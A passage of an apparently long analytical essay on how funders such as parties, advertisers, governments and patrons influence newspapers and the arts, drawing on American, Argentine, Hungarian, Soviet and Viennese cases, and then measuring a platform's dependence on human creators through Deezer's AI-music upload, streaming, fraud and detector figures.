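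Parties had paid for newspapers' loyalty partly with public money. Cities had to publish new laws in local newspapers, and councillors chose which papers got the work. Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, cites a Brooklyn ordinance that allowed payments of up to $100,000, about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars, to four party newspapers. In return, parties expected these papers to support their official decisions and leave out opposing views.

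Newspapers changed how they wrote as they became independent, though independence did not guarantee fairness. Gentzkow and colleagues counted how often papers used "slander", a common way to dismiss an accusation, relative to the neutral word "January". "Slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January" in the 1850s and only a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. During the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal of the 1870s, many Republican papers left out early news that might have harmed their party. Some papers still suppressed stories during the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, but by then most city residents could read them elsewhere.

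A simplified version of Gentzkow and colleagues' model shows how advertising could have helped. Suppose an editor has a story that would embarrass the party supporting the newspaper. Printing it would attract *C* extra readers, each of whom would bring in *a* in advertising revenue and cost *c* in paper and ink. It would also cost the newspaper *L*, the value of the favours the party would withdraw. The editor gains by printing the story if

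*C*(*a* − *c*) > *L*.

With 10,000 extra readers, two cents of advertising revenue per reader and a printing cost of one cent per reader, the story makes a profit of $100. If the party's favours are worth $150, the editor drops it. If advertising revenue rises to three cents per reader, the profit rises to $200 and the editor prints it.

The result would be the same if readers paid the additional cent. In this model, advertising makes a newspaper more independent because it pays the paper for each extra reader, whereas the party pays for silence. Unlike oil revenue, advertising was outside money that a newspaper could earn only by attracting readers. However, the model assumes that *L* stays fixed as readership grows. If politicians would pay more to hide a story from a larger audience, additional advertising might make no difference.

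Newsprint prices also fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910, while cities grew and more newspapers competed for readers. Advertising's share of newspaper income rose from 50 per cent in 1880 to 64 per cent in 1910. Gentzkow and colleagues say they cannot tell which change mattered most, but they estimate that population growth explains about a third of the increase in independent papers' share of circulation.

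Petrova tested the effect of advertising more directly, using a directory that listed the political affiliation and advertising rates of 7,319 newspapers between 1880 and 1885. Where advertising profitability was one standard deviation higher, a newspaper was 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent, depending on the method. Newly founded newspapers showed much the same pattern. The effect is small in any one year, but Petrova estimates that it accounts for 32 per cent of the growth in independent newspapers between 1881 and 1886.

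Independent newspapers might have attracted more advertising because they were independent. To check this, Petrova used local rules about advertising in Massachusetts. Many places restricted outdoor advertising after an 1873 scandal over a patent medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. The restrictions made newspapers more attractive to advertisers for a reason that probably had nothing to do with politics. Other rules limited the distribution of newspapers and handbills in the street, which made newspaper advertising less profitable. Using these rules to predict advertising revenue, Petrova found that a one-standard-deviation increase in revenue raised the probability of independence by 44 to 73 percentage points. These estimates are too large to take literally when compared with the main ones, but they point in the same direction.

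Advertising did not make newspapers independent everywhere. County seats had higher advertising rates than other towns in the same county, yet fewer of their newspapers were independent. The county governments based there had printing contracts to award. Newspapers founded in presidential election years were also more likely to belong to a party. During the period Petrova studied, 280 newspapers went from partisan to independent, but 259 went the other way, mostly because they were short of money.

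### When the advertiser is the government

Governments advertise too, for example to invite bids for contracts or to promote their achievements. Officials who choose where the ads run can use the money to subsidize media outlets. In Argentina, a state news agency that reported to the president's office placed most federal advertising and regularly avoided competitive bidding.

Di Tella and Franceschelli measured how much of the front page Argentina's four main newspapers gave to corruption scandals involving the government of the day from 1998 to 2007, and compared this with the government's monthly spending on advertising in each paper. In months when a newspaper received one standard deviation more advertising money than usual (about 260,000 pesos at 2000 prices), it devoted 0.23 fewer front pages to these scandals.

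This figure compares each newspaper with itself under the same president, so a left-wing president's lasting preference for a left-wing paper cannot explain it. Without that restriction, the link was more than twice as strong, which suggests that political sympathy explains part of that stronger link. Controlling for trends within each presidency weakened the link further and left it only marginally significant. Government advertising had no such link with coverage of scandals that did not involve the government.

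Di Tella and Franceschelli call their result a correlation. Officials may dislike placing advertisements beside corruption stories. A scandal may also sell more newspapers, which leads private advertisers to take space the government would otherwise have bought. But one provincial dispute looks much more like retaliation. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* reported a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén, and according to the newspaper, the province began drastically cutting its advertising there that month. In 2007 Argentina's Supreme Court ruled that the province had violated the newspaper's right to free speech.

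The evidence from Hungary is stronger because some newspapers suddenly changed hands while their readers stayed much the same. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compares advertising by state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, with advertising by private firms. Until 2015, most of the media friendly to the Hungarian right belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, a college roommate of Viktor Orbán, the right-wing prime minister. When the right was in power, state firms shifted 37 percentage points of their advertising spending on the two most important dailies to Simicska's *Magyar Nemzet*.

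A desire among state firms to reach different readers under right-wing governments may not explain that shift. When Simicska's group bought *Metropol*, a free newspaper, in 2011, state firms raised its share of their newspaper advertising from 20 to 50 per cent in a single month, but private firms did not do the same. *Censorship Without Censors* (2014), by the Hungarian media monitoring group Mérték, shows a similar change over a longer period, with *Metropol*'s share of state newspaper advertising rising from 12.8 per cent in 2008 to 49 per cent in 2012.

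State firms also raised the share of their billboard advertising that went to Simicska's companies from 30 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Shared values could explain why the firms supported particular newspapers, but not this shift, because billboards have no editorial line.

To find out what the government received in return, Szeidl and Szucs counted articles about corruption scandals before and after two changes in Orbán's relations with media owners.

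| Event | Advertising by state firms | Share of articles about corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska quarrels with Orbán, February 2015 | His two dailies' share of newspaper advertising falls from 60 to 20 per cent | Rises 1.25 percentage points in *Magyar Nemzet*, compared with another right-wing daily |
| A business group linked to an ally of Orbán buys the news site Origo, 2016 | Origo's share rises 49 to 61 percentage points, compared with private firms' advertising | Falls 1.65 percentage points, compared with its main rival |

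The changes in coverage are larger than they look, because the right-wing daily used for comparison mentioned a scandal in only about 1.3 per cent of its articles after the quarrel.

Several leading journalists also resigned from *Magyar Nemzet* on the day of the quarrel, and some later joined the state media. The paper's new focus on corruption may therefore reflect who was writing it, or Simicska's anger at Orbán, as well as the lost advertising. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs 2021), the published version of the research, used a statistical model to separate owners' beliefs from the exchange of favours and found that both mattered. Szeidl and Szucs add that state advertising can change who owns the media, because it makes newspapers more profitable for investors who support the government.

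Orbán lost power in April 2026 after 16 years in office, a period that ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026) associates with media control and restrictions on press freedom. Two months later, the pro-Orbán publisher Mediaworks gave notice to hundreds of journalists and planned to close several publications, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Orban’s Media Empire Implodes After Election Defeat* (2026). Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026) reported that *Magyar Nemzet*, which had returned to supporting Orbán, had dismissed half its staff and would appear only once a week. The timing is consistent with these outlets having depended on state advertising, but newspapers can also lose readers and private advertisers when the party they support is defeated.

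### Public money and the power to withdraw it

How far a government can influence a broadcaster it funds depends partly on how often it sets the budget. A minister offended by a report can cut a yearly grant within months, but may have left office before a six-year settlement ends. Suppose a report would provoke a cut of 20, and the broadcaster would accept a cut of up to 15 to run it. With yearly grants, it drops the report. With a six-year settlement, suppose the government has an even chance of losing an election before the next budget is set, and its successor would not make the cut. The expected loss is then 10, so the broadcaster runs the report.

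A licence fee, such as the one British households pay to fund the BBC, offers further protection because the money doesn't compete with hospitals and schools in the annual budget. But ministers still set the fee, and viewers who dislike the programmes cannot stop paying unless they also give up watching live television. A long settlement funded by a compulsory fee therefore makes a broadcaster less dependent on politicians in the short run, but also less dependent on its audience than a subscription service is.

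The United States tried to protect its public broadcasters by approving their federal funding two years in advance. But in July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed the money to local stations. The corporation began winding down within weeks, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. Advance funding therefore works only while legislators honour it. Rural stations had relied most heavily on the federal money and have fewer donors to replace it. If they now report less, the lost income would be enough to explain the change, so it would not show whether federal money had made them timid.

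Public money can also increase a government's influence by giving people something they want. In 2009 the Argentine government took over broadcasts of the country's professional football, which had been on paid cable television with private advertising. It then used the broadcasts to send fans political messages.

A broadcaster that satisfies one government can be in trouble with the next. 15min's *Vengrijos premjeras* reports that public outlets close to Orbán stopped broadcasting as Hungary's new government tried to end his control of the media.

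### Subscribers who want loyalty

Relying on readers for money doesn't always make a newspaper independent. In the nineteenth century, American parties told their members they had a duty to subscribe to the local party newspaper, even when it was expensive. An editor who criticised the party could therefore lose subscribers as well as printing contracts. In 1872 the Detroit *Free Press* refused to support Horace Greeley, the Democrats' presidential candidate, and risked losing its status as the party's official newspaper. Petrova reports that its editor had to raise money to buy out a co-owner who disagreed.

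A subscriber may also be paying to help one side in a conflict. naTemat's *Obalili Orbána i wpadli w pułapkę* describes how independent Hungarian media lost viewers and donors after the change of government that gave them more freedom. Perhaps donors thought the emergency was over, or people were tired of politics. An outlet in this position has a financial reason to keep its supporters alarmed, even if the danger has passed.

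A newspaper that depends on subscribers can serve them very well while leaving out facts that they or others need to know, which complicates the view that audiences keep culture responsive. An advertiser that wants to reach supporters of both parties might prefer a newspaper that does not drive either group away.

### One payer or many

The American newspapers gained independence when revenue from many advertisers gave them an alternative to relying on one party. Suppose a newspaper with revenue of 100 has a story that would bring in another 2, but would also drive away one advertiser. If the newspaper has 100 advertisers who each pay 1, it still gains 1 by publishing. If the advertiser it offends pays 60, it loses 58. Payers, like the creators in the earlier example, have more leverage when they act together.

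Government agencies provided about 75 per cent of media outlets' advertising income in the Argentine province of Tierra del Fuego, according to a report cited by Di Tella and Franceschelli. Among the national newspapers, the government supplied 29 per cent of advertising for the small *Página 12* in April 2004 but less than 5 per cent for *Clarín* and *La Nación*, which had far more readers. According to Nieman Lab's account of the research, corruption coverage in the two larger papers was less sensitive to government advertising.

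*Clarín*'s size did not make it fully independent, because a company with thousands of customers can still depend on one government for permission to operate. When foreign creditors threatened to take over its parent company, Congress passed a law limiting foreign ownership of cultural businesses, and the government later extended the company's cable television licences for ten years.

Having many payers also helps only if they decide independently. The Argentine magazine *Noticias* was highly critical of the government, and an official called denying it state advertising a "political decision". After *Noticias* sued, its editor said that private advertising had fallen by half even though circulation was growing. Many private companies in Argentina depended on the government for contracts, regulated prices or favourable rules, so they had their own reasons to avoid the magazine. In *This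 is how politics distorts the advertising market in Hungary*, Máriás describes how political pressure similarly steered private advertisers away from some outlets.

Foreign companies are harder for a government to pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Old Tricks, New Tech* reports that investigative outlets in Turkey, Hungary and Serbia stayed open thanks to advertising revenue from services such as Google Ads. This is nearly the opposite of the rentier prediction, because money from abroad helped journalists tell the public what the government wanted to hide. But the outlets also came to depend on the advertising services. Even with thousands of advertisers, a change in Google's rules can stop the revenue at once if it all arrives through Google.

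A single payer also finds it harder to hide a story when there are many newspapers. In a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, which Gentzkow and colleagues use, a politician who wants to suppress a scandal must pay each newspaper as much as it could earn by being the only one to publish. If an exclusive is worth 5, silencing one newspaper costs 5 and silencing ten costs 50. Among large American cities with a daily, the share with only party newspapers fell from 78 per cent in 1870 to about 15 per cent in 1920.

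For the rentier analogy, what the payers want and whether they can act together matter more than whether the money comes from outside the audience. Newspapers became more useful when many advertisers competed for readers, but a government that paid them to stay silent made them less useful. A subscription platform without musicians would still have many payers, unless most of its income began to come from one sponsor or from one company that controlled its access to customers.

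### Reporters on both sides of the comparison

There is good evidence that funders can influence content, especially from Hungary and from coverage of car recalls, but it does not show that creators have the same influence. The newspapers in these studies employed reporters before and after their funding changed, so the comparisons cannot show what happens when an institution stops needing reporters.

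The American case is even harder to interpret because newspapers were also hiring more reporters as they broke with the parties. Before the 1840s, they rarely employed full-time reporters. By the 1870s, a typical big-city daily had perhaps two dozen, along with several editors. Gentzkow and colleagues treat this hiring as an investment that became worthwhile as the market grew. But if reporters also resisted pressure from parties, newspapers may have improved partly because they depended more on creators.

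In the model, a newspaper first decides how much to spend on finding stories and then whether to print what it finds. If AI made reporting cheaper, the newspaper would find more stories, but the condition for printing them, *C*(*a* − *c*) > *L*, would stay the same. Replacing reporters would therefore not make the newspaper in the model more willing to suppress a scandal. However, the model does not include reporters who might leak a suppressed story, so it omits one of the main reasons to expect that replacing reporters would do harm.

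Reporters can also introduce bias. Gentzkow and colleagues speculate that, as reporters grow richer, more of them might accept lower pay for the chance to promote their views. Replacing them with an AI system could then make coverage more balanced, depending on what the owner and the system's developer wanted.

Car recalls would be a good subject for the comparison proposed earlier between newspapers that have switched to AI and similar ones that have not. If the AI papers covered their advertisers' recalls less than the other papers did, but covered other companies' recalls just as much, that would suggest reporters had been resisting pressure from advertisers.

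Petrova found one hint that creators' wishes mattered. Independent weekly newspapers had smaller circulations than party weeklies, so the prospect of more readers cannot fully explain their independence. They may have served readers whom the party papers ignored. Petrova also suggests that editors valued the freedom to print their own opinions and that advertising let them afford it. If so, a publisher with the same advertising revenue and no human editors could afford independence but might have nobody who wanted it.

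## What patron-funded and state-funded art shows

Unlike newspapers, which usually need readers even when advertisers or parties supply most of the money, courts, churches and states have often paid for music, books and plays without needing the public to buy them. Some of these patrons paid for work that people still admire, even though they had little reason to please anyone but themselves if institutions serve only those they depend on. They also had to reach agreements with the artists who made the work.

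### Princes and concertgoers in Vienna

When Joseph Haydn went to work for the princes of Esterházy in 1761, his music did not have to sell tickets. The prince paid for it and gave Haydn bonuses for the compositions he liked best. Nobody asked the public for support, so the public could not withhold it.

Haydn, however, could leave. *Joseph Haydn and Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart* (Baumert, 2023) describes how the prince usually raised Haydn's pay when he mentioned a possible job abroad. Haydn started on 400 florins a year and was earning nearly 1,000 by the mid-1770s, not counting his wine, firewood and candles. The prince also paid for repairs both times Haydn's house burned.

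Haydn could also complain through his music. Jane Takes On History's *The Secret Behind Our Legacy of Magnificent Music* (2022) retells the story of the Farewell Symphony, which he wrote when the prince was keeping his musicians away from home longer than they wanted. In the finale, the players stop one by one, snuff out their candles and leave, until only two violinists remain. The prince understood the message and let the musicians go.

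Haydn's threats worked because other patrons wanted composers too. Vaubel (2005), in *The Role of Competition in the Rise of Baroque and Renaissance Music*, argues that rivalry between courts helped Italy and Germany produce the best-known composers of the period before Haydn's. Germany alone had about 300 principalities, whose rulers sought prestige by hiring musicians and were eager for new styles. Vaubel found that 21 famous composers stayed in each court post for an average of 7.4 years in Italy and Germany, compared with 29.8 years in France and Britain, where one royal court dominated each country.

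This evidence is rough because only six of the 21 composers were French or British, and a short stay doesn't always mean a composer had a better offer. Georg Philipp Telemann, for example, lost a court post when his employer needed to save money. Leaving could also be risky. When Johann Sebastian Bach tried to move from Weimar to Köthen in 1717, he spent four weeks in prison before he could leave.

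Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart gave up a salaried post in Salzburg in 1781 to work for himself in Vienna. The economist William Baumol and his wife Hilda estimated that he earned about 2,500 florins a year from concerts, lessons, commissions, a little publishing and, later, a court stipend, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mozart's Genius Was Well Rewarded*. One good concert could bring in 1,000 florins or more, at least twice what the leader of the court orchestra earned in a year.

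Mozart's paying audience was narrow. A subscription to six of his concerts cost 13.5 florins, which the Baumols equated to about $900 in modern wages, and he often played in private salons where the host decided what to pay. Vienna's market therefore consisted largely of people who might otherwise have been patrons. The main difference from patronage was that Mozart had many such customers, and none could order him about as the Archbishop of Salzburg had.

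Mozart's customers could lose interest, though. According to Baumert, he never appeared as a soloist between 1788 and 1790, and a concert series he tried to organise in 1789 failed. War with the Turks had made his customers poorer, and they may also have grown tired of him. By then he was court composer, at 800 florins a year. The emperor asked for little in return except dance music, and may have appointed him partly to stop him from going abroad.

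In 1788 this salary made up almost four-fifths of Mozart's recorded earnings, although the records omit his fees from pupils and publishers. He wrote his last three symphonies that year. He may have hoped to perform them at concerts, so they are not a clear example of patronage funding music that audiences would not pay for. But the salary required little work and helped to support him when few people were buying tickets.

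Composers moved from patrons to the market gradually. Scherer (2001), in *The Evolution of Free-Lance Music Composition, 1650–1900*, traced the careers of 645 composers. Among those who wrote fewer than two operas, 7.4 per cent of those born between 1650 and 1699 did a significant amount of freelance composing, compared with 49.5 per cent of those born between 1800 and 1849. Because Scherer chose composers whose music was still available on recordings and Vaubel chose ones who are still famous, neither study can show how much dull music the courts paid for.

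### The Soviet Writers' Union

Unlike artists who could turn to a rival prince, writers in the Soviet Union had no alternative patron. In April 1932 the Communist Party's Central Committee set up a single Union of Soviet Writers and dissolved all other literary organisations. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The First Congress of Soviet Writers*, the union gave its members a dependable living, assigned work to journalists and controlled which publishing house published which books. Composers and film-makers had their own unions.

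The Soviet state paid for literature, and officials of the writers' union chose what to publish, following the Party's wishes. The encyclopedia article *Union of Soviet Writers* explains that the union controlled members' housing, medical care and holidays, and gave the best to those who cooperated. It could censure members or block their work. Under Stalin, the authorities expected its leaders to approve the arrest or execution of members. After 1953 its worst punishment was expulsion, which ended a writer's legal career because only members could write as their main occupation. In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky, who was not a member, to internal exile for "parasitism".

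Readers could ignore an approved novel without putting the author's flat at risk, and no independent publisher could legally offer them anything else. Much of the resulting work was socialist realism, the official style, which showed Soviet life advancing towards communism. Some readers typed out and passed on banned texts, a practice known as samizdat.

The union also supported writers who turned against it. After its branch in Ryazan expelled the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in 1969, seven Moscow writers visited a union secretary to object. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Writers Union expels Solzhenitsyn, Nov 1969 (11.1)* (2013), a translation from an underground journal, reports that they demanded a full and public discussion. The Party then summoned some of its members among the protesters. Solzhenitsyn's expulsion stood, but officials had to deal with complaints from well-known authors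 whom they could not easily replace.

One of the seven, Vladimir Voinovich, was still defying the officials in 1974. In a letter quoted in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Vladimir Voinovich, Feb 1974 (32.17-2)* (2020), he wrote, "I say what I think, while you say what you are ordered to." Foreign publishers offered writers like him a way around the union. A Paris press had published Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* in Russian two months earlier. But the government had created an agency that sought to be the only channel for selling Soviet authors' rights and collecting their royalties. If it had succeeded, authors would have lost their other source of income.

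The Soviet case fits the idea that institutions treat creators according to how much they need them. The state gave writers flats and holidays because it wanted books and needed writers to produce them. It also needed to control those writers, since anyone who could write a convincing novel in favour of the Party could probably write one against it.

### An arts council at arm's length

Most Western governments that fund the arts try to keep politicians out of the choice of work, an approach known as the arm's length principle. Arts Council England receives its money from the government and the National Lottery but decides for itself which organisations to support, and those organisations choose their own plays and exhibitions. Taxpayers who dislike a production cannot withhold their taxes, but they can stay at home, and most subsidised theatres also need to sell tickets. *War Horse*, for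 instance, opened at the subsidised National Theatre in 2007 and went on to long commercial runs in London and New York.

The principle still leaves organisations dependent on a single funder. The Art Newspaper (2025) reported that changes to the council's funding plans would probably affect almost 1,000 organisations. A theatre director who falls out with the council has few other sources for the same money, much as a Soviet novelist had few other publishers. However, the director can still put on the play and doesn't risk exile.

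Margaret Hodge, the former culture minister who reviewed the council for the government, told a UK parliamentary committee that many mayors had also asked to distribute the money in their own areas. She opposed this because she wanted to keep politics out of the decisions. Her review, *Arts Council England*, recommended keeping the council and strengthening the principle at every level of government, and ministers accepted all her recommendations.

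In *Hodge Review of Arts Council England*, her response to the review, Nandy (2026) complained that the arts had been treated over the past decade as a luxury, a nuisance or a weapon. As a Labour culture secretary, she was mostly describing her Conservative opponents' years in office, but her complaint shows how easily a minister can imagine the arm's-length principle failing. Ministers still set the council's budget, and they can weaken a critical theatre without commenting on its plays by giving the council too little to fund everyone.

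### The Kennedy Center since 2025

The John F. Kennedy Center in Washington had less protection. In February 2025 President Donald Trump removed trustees appointed by his predecessor, and the new board elected him chairman. Medill on the Hill's *Artists wary of Trump's unprecedented takeover of the Kennedy Center* (2025) notes that no president had held the position before. The timeline in BroadwayWorld's *Inside the Kennedy Center Upheaval* shows that within days the center had cancelled a tour of *Finn*, a children's musical about a young shark, and removed a Pride concert from its programme.

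Trump controlled the Kennedy Center's board, but artists and audiences could still leave. *Hamilton* was among the first productions to withdraw, according to WYSU's *Here's who's canceled their Kennedy Center performances since Trump took over* (2026). The Washington National Opera left in January 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the opera's subscription revenue had fallen 15 per cent early in its first sales campaign after the takeover.

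Sales fell much further after the board added Trump's name to the center in December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kennedy Center finances deteriorated sharply after Trump name change* (2026) describes internal documents in which officials expected revenue of about $124 million for the year, against a budget of $220 million. They expected earned income, including ticket sales, to fall 70 per cent short of its target and donations to fall 25 per cent short. A spokesperson blamed earlier mismanagement and said that Trump's name had attracted new donors. Most other large arts organisations had ended the previous year with small surpluses, so a general decline in the arts is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

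The Kennedy Center was unusually exposed to losing its audience because it normally earned more from tickets than from donations, whereas the average arts charity gets about 60 per cent of its income from donors. A rich enough patron could have made up for the lost ticket sales. In September 2026 Trump wrote that he had raised $17 million to keep the center running (Parks, 2026, *Trump vows to delay Kennedy Center renovation until name allowed on venue*). That would cover less than a fifth of the revenue shortfall. The board voted that month to close the center immediately, officially for renovations, and CBS News' *Upheaval at the Kennedy Center* (2026) reported that it was still closed in December.

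This episode can't show whether artists or audiences had more leverage, because each group's withdrawal worsened the other's. Cancellations leave audiences with less to buy tickets for, and empty seats make companies less willing to come. AI-made shows might have filled the gaps in the programme, but they would not have won back people who stayed away because of the name on the building.

### Markets, subsidies and neglected work

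The economist Tyler Cowen argues in his book *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998) that markets serve artists and audiences better than critics of commerce suppose. In a rich society with many buyers, an artist can refuse one and still make a living, and small groups can pay for tastes that no prince or committee shares. Mozart's income from many customers supports this view up to 1787. The Soviet union had one payer, which is nearly the opposite of what Cowen recommends.

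Cowen's case is stronger where artists can charge for their work. Vaubel, drawing partly on Cowen, explains that composers needed patrons more than painters did, because a painter could sell a canvas to one owner, but courts freely copied one another's music. Napoleon's conquests later brought copyright to some Italian states but not others, which made it possible to test its effects. Giorcelli and Moser found that basic copyright increased the number of new operas and their quality, measured by their popularity and how long they lasted. Making copyright last longer brought no comparable benefit.

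If AI makes copyright harder to enforce, creators could return to something like the composers' position, with a large public that enjoys their work but no good way to charge for it. Patronage would then matter more than it does now.

The case for subsidy rests on work that the market neglects. Live performance becomes more expensive as other industries grow more productive, a problem now called the Baumol effect. Marketplace's *What 18th century music can teach us about the 21st century economy* (2024) points out that Handel's *Messiah* takes as much time and skill to play today as it did in the 1740s. Suppose a factory worker and a violinist each earn 20 an hour. If new machines double the factory's hourly output and its wages rise to 40, its goods cost no more to make than before. But the orchestra must also pay about 40 to keep its violinist, so each concert costs twice as much, and there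 will be fewer concerts without subsidy or richer audiences.

A music generator doesn't have this problem, because it gets cheaper as computers do. This weakens the case for subsidising music in general, but strengthens the case for subsidising live musicians if the public values live playing for its own sake.

The evidence does not consistently show that either patronage or markets produce better art. In *Patronage and Market in the Creation of Opera*, King (2001) found strong support for the idea that patronage produces better work in opera from the Holy Roman Empire and Italy between 1751 and 1790, but Italian opera between 1810 and 1840 suggested that this was not a general rule. Patronage seems to produce good work when patrons compete with one another and want to be admired for their taste, and markets seem to do so when creators can charge for what they make.

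### Patrons who need neither audiences nor creators

The princes and the Soviet state largely did not depend on paying audiences, but they still needed people to write the music and the books. A platform that replaces its musicians with AI and keeps selling subscriptions still needs a paying audience but no longer needs the musicians.

| | Needs human creators | Can do without human creators |
|---|---|---|
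| **Needs a paying audience** | A record label or commercial theatre | A subscription service with AI-made music |
| **Needs no paying audience** | Haydn's prince, the Soviet state | A government or rich patron commissioning AI-made work |

The history of patronage is therefore poor evidence about the subscription service. If Soviet publishers ignored their readers, it was probably because they did not need their readers' money, whereas the service needs its subscribers' money. The history is more relevant to a government that commissions AI-made films or songs, because that government would depend on neither human creators nor paying audiences.

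A government that no longer needed human writers would not have to offer them flats and holidays in return for cooperation. It would employ no novelist who might send a manuscript to Paris, and it would face no delegation of famous authors asking for a public meeting. The prince heard Haydn's Farewell Symphony because the musicians he relied on wanted to go home, whereas a music generator would have given him a symphony that carried no such complaint.

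The patron's motives would matter more in that case, because fewer people would be there to resist them. A ruler who wants to impress other rulers would still have a reason to seek good work. AI-made music that anyone can have is not very impressive, so he might keep hiring human musicians because they are expensive. A ruler who wants to persuade the public needs people to watch, even if they don't pay. The Kennedy Center's empty seats suggest that taking over a well-known institution does not mean keeping its audience. A state that controls the schools or every television channel would find it easier to reach people.

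People would still create even if institutions no longer needed them. If the Soviet government had dropped every novelist from the Writers' Union, it would still have had to search flats for typescripts. AI generators might even help the state's opponents, if they could get access to one the state did not control. But writers would lose the income, reputation and contacts that made officials hesitate before punishing them.

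None of these cases can show how large that loss would be, because every patron in them employed human artists. Historians know that some Soviet writers resisted and that some good books appeared, but not how many of those books the officials would have allowed anyway. It is similarly hard to tell why the music Haydn wrote for his prince was good. If it was good mainly because the prince had taste, a prince with a capable generator might do nearly as well. If it was good because Haydn kept offering things the prince had not thought to ask for, a patron who got only what he requested would have heard much less of it.

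## How to measure a platform's dependence on human creators

The historical patrons all needed living artists, so testing the rentier analogy requires a way to tell when a platform no longer does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people and how much from AI. They want to monitor human influence over culture in general, but a platform could calculate the same share for its own content.

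Their proposal measures the human share of what people consume. Researchers could also measure the human share of new works or of payments. They could estimate how much revenue a platform would lose if its creators left, or how much human work AI companies still need for training. These five measures can differ widely. The music service Deezer publishes enough data to compare the human shares of consumption and new works.

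### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Deezer has run a detector for AI-generated music since January 2025. The first two columns below come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) and, for late 2025, from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The last column is the number of other tracks, calculated from the first two.

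| | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10 per cent | 90,000 |
| Late 2025 | 50,000 | 34 per cent | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44 per cent | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Just over 50 per cent at peak | About 90,000 |

Deezer announced the last figure in July. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) took it to mean that AI supplied more than half of June's uploads. But a later Deezer announcement, Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), specifies that the share passed half "on peak days", so the average for June may have been slightly under half.

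Deezer's dependence on people has fallen from 90 per cent to about 50 per cent when measured by their share of new works, but has barely changed when measured by listening. Fully AI-generated tracks drew about 0.5 per cent of streams in late 2025 and between 1 and 3 per cent in mid-2026, so at least 97 per cent of streams still went to other tracks.

The human share of uploads fell because AI tracks were added, while the number of other tracks hardly changed. This fall doesn't by itself show that the platform depends less on human creators. If listeners don't play the AI tracks, the platform needs human musicians as much as before.

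The human share of the whole catalogue is no better a measure of dependence. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* puts the 13.4 million AI tracks that Deezer found in 2025 at roughly 1 per cent of its 120 million songs, but the correct figure is about 11 per cent. Deezer now plans to delete AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months, which will raise the human share of its catalogue without increasing its need for musicians.

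### Fraudulent streams

Many streams of AI tracks come from automated accounts, not listeners. Fraudsters upload songs, use these accounts to play them and collect the royalties. According to Deezer, up to 85 per cent of streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across its catalogue. Deezer pays no royalties on the fraudulent streams it detects. If the same rate held in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up only about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

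Deezer's figures don't establish its conclusion that people upload AI music mainly to commit fraud. The figures describe streams, and Deezer also reports that most AI tracks are never streamed. An unstreamed birthday song that a hobbyist uploaded for fun would look the same in the data as a track that a fraudster uploaded but never played.

AI tracks would also have accounted for only about a twentieth of the fraudulent streams on Deezer in 2025, because they made up 0.5 per cent of all streams and 85 per cent of those were fake.

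### How the detector works

An AI music generator usually composes in a compressed form, which a decoder then expands into sound. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain that this expansion leaves faint peaks at predictable frequencies. These frequencies depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it was trained on. Deezer's researchers published a method that averages a track's frequencies over time, subtracts the smooth background and checks whether the remaining peaks fit a known pattern.

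Simple editing can defeat this method. Playing a track 10 per cent faster moves a peak at 8,000 hertz to 8,800, where the detector doesn't check for it. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, solve this by putting frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Changing the speed then shifts every peak by the same distance, because log(1.1*f*) = log *f* + log 1.1, and the detector can shift its pattern along the scale until it matches the peaks.

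Deezer claims its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, that would mean about 180 misses and fewer than 9 false alarms, too few to noticeably affect the upload figures.

Deezer's own researchers have been more cautious about detecting AI music. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reached 99.8 per cent accuracy with an early detector. But when they shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, it caught only 1 to 3 per cent of the audio from two common families of decoder. Retraining it on altered tracks restored its accuracy, but they expect there will always be a new alteration or generator that a detector wasn't trained on.

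*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the published Deezer method. Its accuracy on unaltered tracks, averaged across human and AI music, was 97.6 per cent. But it missed 37 per cent of human songs that AI had remixed, and 94 per cent of AI tracks with altered pitch or timing. It also wrongly flagged as AI 5.6 per cent of a separate set of human recordings uploaded before 2010. Deezer's commercial detector may well do better, but outsiders cannot inspect it.

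AI tracks that Deezer fails to detect affect its listening figures more than its upload figures, because it can recommend them like any other track. Suppose a tenth of AI tracks go undetected and each gets ten times as many streams as a detected one. The undetected tracks would then get slightly more streams than all the detected ones together, and AI's true share of streams would be about double the published share.

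Deezer also counts a song as human if AI made only part of it. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tries to estimate what proportion of a song's separate parts, such as vocals and drums, came from AI. Without such an estimate, a song with a human voice and an AI-generated band counts as entirely human, even though the session players have lost the work.

### What a detection seller's figures are worth

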